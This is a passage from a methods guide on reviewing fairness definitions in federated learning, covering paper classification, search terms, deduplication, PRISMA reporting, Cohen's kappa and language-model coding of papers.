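FOCUS is harder to classify because its description and its formula suggest different categories. Chu and colleagues say their definition accounts for clients' different contributions, and Carey and Wu classify it as desert-based. But the formula compares clients' loss gaps, and Erraji and colleagues credit FOCUS with being the first to propose loss gap parity.

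A reviewer can decide between these readings by asking what happens when a client contributes more. Suppose a hospital collects ten times as many scans of the same quality. Its best achievable loss stays the same, because that depends on how hard the scans are to read, not how many there are. The FOCUS criterion therefore entitles the hospital to nothing extra, whereas a rule based on desert should reward the additional work. Carey and Wu's reading has some basis, since a client with cleaner data can end up with a lower loss than one with noisy data. But FOCUS requires equal gaps, so it gets a performance label with "equal gain" as the rule.

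Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng say that *CoRe-Fed* provides "collaborative fairness", which they define in the usual way. Their server gives client $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{f_i}\right)^{\gamma}\sigma(k\rho_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part, and $\rho_i$ is how closely its internal representation of the data matches the federation's average. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ and $k$ are settings. Suppose two clients match the average equally well, but one took part in all of the last four rounds and the other in only one. At $\gamma=2$, one of the values in the tests, the client that was mostly absent gets 16 times the weight. At $\gamma=0.5$ it gets twice the weight.

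The formula gives clients lower weights the more they have participated. This makes up for missed turns, so the paper gets a participation label. It is nearly the opposite of rewarding contribution, and every client receives the same shared model anyway. The paper also gets a primary performance label, because one experiment compares accuracy across clients. That label deserves a low confidence rating, since the main table reports distances between clients' models and the shared one, and two models with very different parameters can be equally accurate. The abstract mentions that weights depend on participation history, but a reviewer has to read the equation to find out that more participation lowers them.

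The last case, *FedFair^3* (Javaherian, Panta and colleagues, 2024), combines three kinds of fairness. Clients with similar resources should have equal chances of selection, accuracy should be in proportion to a client's resources and capability, and no client should take part in too many rounds. However, the paper reports that variance in accuracy across clients fell by 18% when clients had similar data and by 55% when they did not. Lower variance is evidence of equal accuracy, not of accuracy in proportion to resources. The paper therefore gets performance as its primary label, participation as a secondary one, and no collaborative label.

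Taik and colleagues cite the preprint of this paper under participation fairness and the conference version under performance fairness. Each citation is defensible, but together they make one paper with two aims look like two separate papers.

| Paper | Own label | What the method does | What the results measure | Labels, primary first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic method | Good-intent fairness | Minimises the largest loss over mixtures of domains | Accuracy in the worst domain | Performance |
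| q-FFL | Uniform accuracy across devices | Gives more weight to clients with high losses | Variance, worst and best tenth of clients | Performance |
| FOCUS | Fairness via agent-awareness | Trains a model for each cluster of similar clients | Largest difference in loss gap | Performance |
| *CoRe-Fed* | Collaborative and representation fairness | Gives more weight to clients that are often absent | Distance between models, accuracy per client | Performance, participation |
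| FedFair3 | Threefold fairness | Selects by loss and capability, and avoids repeated choices | Variance of accuracy, training time | Performance, participation |

### One label or several

Reviewers can give each paper only its primary label or every label that applies. With single labels, the shares add up to 100%, as they do in Taik and colleagues' review of 121 papers. The results are simple to chart but leave out any second aim a paper has. For example, Donahue and Kleinberg's paper on egalitarian and proportional fairness appears in that review only under collaborative fairness, although it also analyses equal errors.

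If papers can have more than one label, the percentages of papers with each label can add up to more than 100%, because a paper with two labels is counted twice. For example, if 75 of 100 papers have one label and 25 have two, there are 125 labels in total and the percentages add up to 125%. Reviewers should state that each percentage is a share of papers, not of labels.

The review should also report which labels occur together. The table below does this for the invented review. The diagonal shows the total for each definition, and the other cells show the number of papers with both labels.

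| | Performance | Group | Collaborative | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 45 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Group | 8 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Collaborative | 4 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| Participation | 9 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

Nine papers concern both performance and participation fairness. They make up 60% of the participation papers but only 20% of the performance papers, so a review should give the count and let readers work out both percentages. Only three papers concern participation fairness alone. If a review gave each paper a single label and put the other twelve participation papers under different labels, the share for participation fairness would be 3% instead of 15%.

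A paper with three labels is counted in three label pairs, so the number of papers with one, two and three labels belongs beside the table of pairs. Reporting each paper's primary label also lets readers compare the review with older ones.

### Search terms that find the missing papers

A search needs terms for mechanisms as well as "fair" and "bias", because papers on incentives and client selection often don't mention fairness in their titles. CoRe-Fed cites one such paper, *Redefining Contributions* (2024), for its method of rewarding clients by Shapley value.

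| Terms to add | A paper they would find |
|---|---|
| incentive, reward, payment | Procaccia and colleagues on incentives |
| contribution, Shapley, free-rider | *Redefining Contributions* |
| client selection, participant selection | Huang and colleagues on volatile clients |
| disparity, discrimination, demographic | Cui and colleagues on algorithmic disparity |
| agnostic, minimax, worst-case | Mohri and colleagues |

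A search for "federated" can also miss relevant papers, because some say "collaborative machine learning" or use only the name of a method that begins with "Fed". One example is *FedPot*, the only paper on collaborative fairness that Taik and colleagues credit with relevant data. Its title describes an "incentivized" detector for smart grids and contains neither "federated" nor "fair". They used DBLP, which searches titles and other bibliographic details but not abstracts, so it is unclear from their published search terms how they found the paper. Another team repeating the search would probably miss it.

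Broader terms also bring in many irrelevant papers. Most papers on client selection aim only for speed or accuracy, so the codebook excludes them. Searching abstracts as well as titles adds more to read. To check whether the effort is worthwhile, a reviewer can list 30 papers that a good search should find, for example from earlier surveys, and count how many the search returns. If it returns 24, the reviewer can look for further terms in the titles and abstracts of the missing six.

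### Merging preprints and published versions

The same research may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. A review should count it once, classify the latest published version, and note any change in the definition of fairness between versions.

Software that looks for identical titles will miss some duplicates. Taik and colleagues' reference list still contains FedFair3 twice, with different typesetting codes for the raised 3. If both entries were among the 121 papers, the review counted the same research twice. A title can also change between versions. Donahue and Kleinberg's *Fairness in model-sharing games* began as a 2021 preprint called *Models of fairness in federated learning*, so a title search for "federated" would find only the preprint. Comparing authors and abstracts as well as titles catches most such duplicates.

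Identifiers can mislead too, because a preprint and its published version often have different ones. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a language model checking references treated such pairs as mismatches, while a human annotator recognised them as versions of the same work.

The opposite mistake is to merge different works with similar names. CoreFed, which Carey and Wu list as a desert-based method, is older than CoRe-Fed and unrelated to it.

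### Reporting the review

The usual guide to reporting a review is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). Page and colleagues published the current version in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2021. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) summarises the PRISMA steps: stating the review's purpose and the criteria for including papers, running a reproducible search, screening the results, extracting data and synthesising it.

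A review of fairness definitions should publish the exact search terms for each database, the date of the search, and the codebook with its rules for ties. It should also report how many papers were left after each step and why the others were excluded. PRISMA provides a flow diagram for these counts, and fitting every number into one diagram makes discrepancies obvious, such as Mir and colleagues' two totals for the papers they read in full. The review should also publish the full table of codes, so that a reader who disagrees with how FOCUS was classified can move it to another category and recalculate the shares.

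### Double coding and Cohen's kappa

Classification involves judgement, so two people should code at least a sample of the papers without seeing each other's answers. Taik and colleagues give no figure for agreement between coders in their account of their method.

Suppose two coders read 100 papers and decide whether each concerns performance fairness.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
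|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| First coder: no | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

They agree on 80 papers, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. If the coders had assigned their answers at random, but with the same totals, both would have said yes to a share of $0.42\times0.38=0.16$ of the papers and no to $0.58\times0.62=0.36$. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

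$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx0.58$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a common scale by Landis and Koch, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. These boundaries are conventions. With 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.58 runs from about 0.42 to 0.75, so the agreement could be moderate or substantial.

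The disagreements matter more than the band kappa falls in, because the share for performance fairness could be anything from 30% to 50%, depending on how the coders settle the 20 papers they disagree on. They should calculate kappa before they discuss these papers, then look for a pattern. For instance, if most of the 12 papers that only the first coder accepted use a minimax objective, the codebook needs a clearer rule about it. A third person can decide the remaining cases.

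When papers can have several labels, each definition needs its own kappa, because a single figure could hide a definition that the coders find difficult. For a rare definition, kappa can be low even when the coders agree on most papers. Suppose both coders find participation fairness in the same 3 papers, each finds it in 3 more that the other doesn't, and both say no to the remaining 91. They agree on 94% of papers, but kappa is only 0.47, since they agree on just 3 of the 9 papers that either of them chose. The review should report both the percentage and kappa. If both coders say yes to every paper, or both say no to every paper, chance agreement is 1 and kappa can't be calculated.

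Percentage agreement also depends on the number of categories. In Saghi and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 66% of papers when choosing among 22 research problems and on 86% when choosing among three attitudes to AI. The kappas were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.68, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is far more likely with three categories.

### Coding with language models

A language model can code hundreds of papers in far less time than people need. Cinar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 fill in the same form that human reviewers had completed for 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. The reviewers took about a year, and each model's run cost less than $10. The models' answers matched the final human answers 78% and 82% of the time. Two human reviewers had agreed 74% of the time on average, before a third person settled their differences. These percentages are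 not directly comparable, because the final answers included the third person's decisions.

The models scored 81% and 84% on the form's single-answer questions, but only 58% and 66% on "check all that apply" questions, even with partial credit for overlapping answers. Assigning several fairness labels to a paper is a task of the second type, so asking a separate yes-or-no question about each definition may work better, although Cinar and colleagues did not test this. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

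Other studies from 2026 report results ranging from excellent to useless. Saghi and colleagues compared a model with two people on 88 papers and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), the kappa between coders and a model was 0.58 for identifying the methods in an abstract and 0.81 for deciding whether those methods were AI. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 and 0.81 for two sets of labels from GPT-5.4-mini. Those figures may be too high, because the human coders were auditing the model's answers and the 150 papers had also been used to calibrate the categories.

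In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people and two models rated 280 papers for relevance. The two people's ratings matched each other only fairly well, and the models' ratings hardly matched theirs. Only 6 of the 31 papers that both people rated most relevant were among the models' top choices.

| Study | Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
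| Saghi and colleagues | Research problem, 22 categories | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Saghi and colleagues | Attitude to AI, 3 categories | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| *When AI Meets Science* | AI or other method | – | 0.81 |
| *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* | Type of research idea | – | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *Writing literature reviews with AI* | Relevance | 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.17 |

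The most likely explanation for this range is that the tasks differ. Whether a method is AI has a fairly definite answer, while relevance depends on what the reviewer wants to write. Fairness definitions probably fall in between. An exclusion test such as "every client receives the same model" has a definite answer in most papers, but deciding whether FOCUS rewards contribution requires an argument. None of these studies tested a model on fairness definitions, so a review team has to run its own test.

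The codebook can also serve as the model's instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave people and 13 models the same explicit coding instructions. Its template has seven parts: the coder's role, the topic, a description of the data, the categories, the rules for choosing between them, the wording of the labels, and steps for reasoning. For fairness papers, the four questions can serve as the reasoning steps, and the model should quote the equation or table behind each answer. It also needs the full paper, because the abstract alone would have given it the wrong answer on CoRe-Fed.

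A sensible approach is for two people to code 100 papers before seeing the model's answers. The model then codes the same papers, and the team compares its kappa for each definition with the kappa between the two people. If it does about as well, it can code the rest. Running a second model helps find errors. Cinar and colleagues suggest that low agreement between models may be a sign of invented answers. If the models agree with each other but not with the human record, the record may be wrong. People should read every paper on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rest, since both models can make the same mistake.

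Using a language model to screen papers carries a different risk, because nobody may ever look at a paper it wrongly rejects. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends ways to measure models' performance at this step. PRISMA asks reviewers to describe any automation tools they used. For a language model, that description should include the version, the date and the full instructions.
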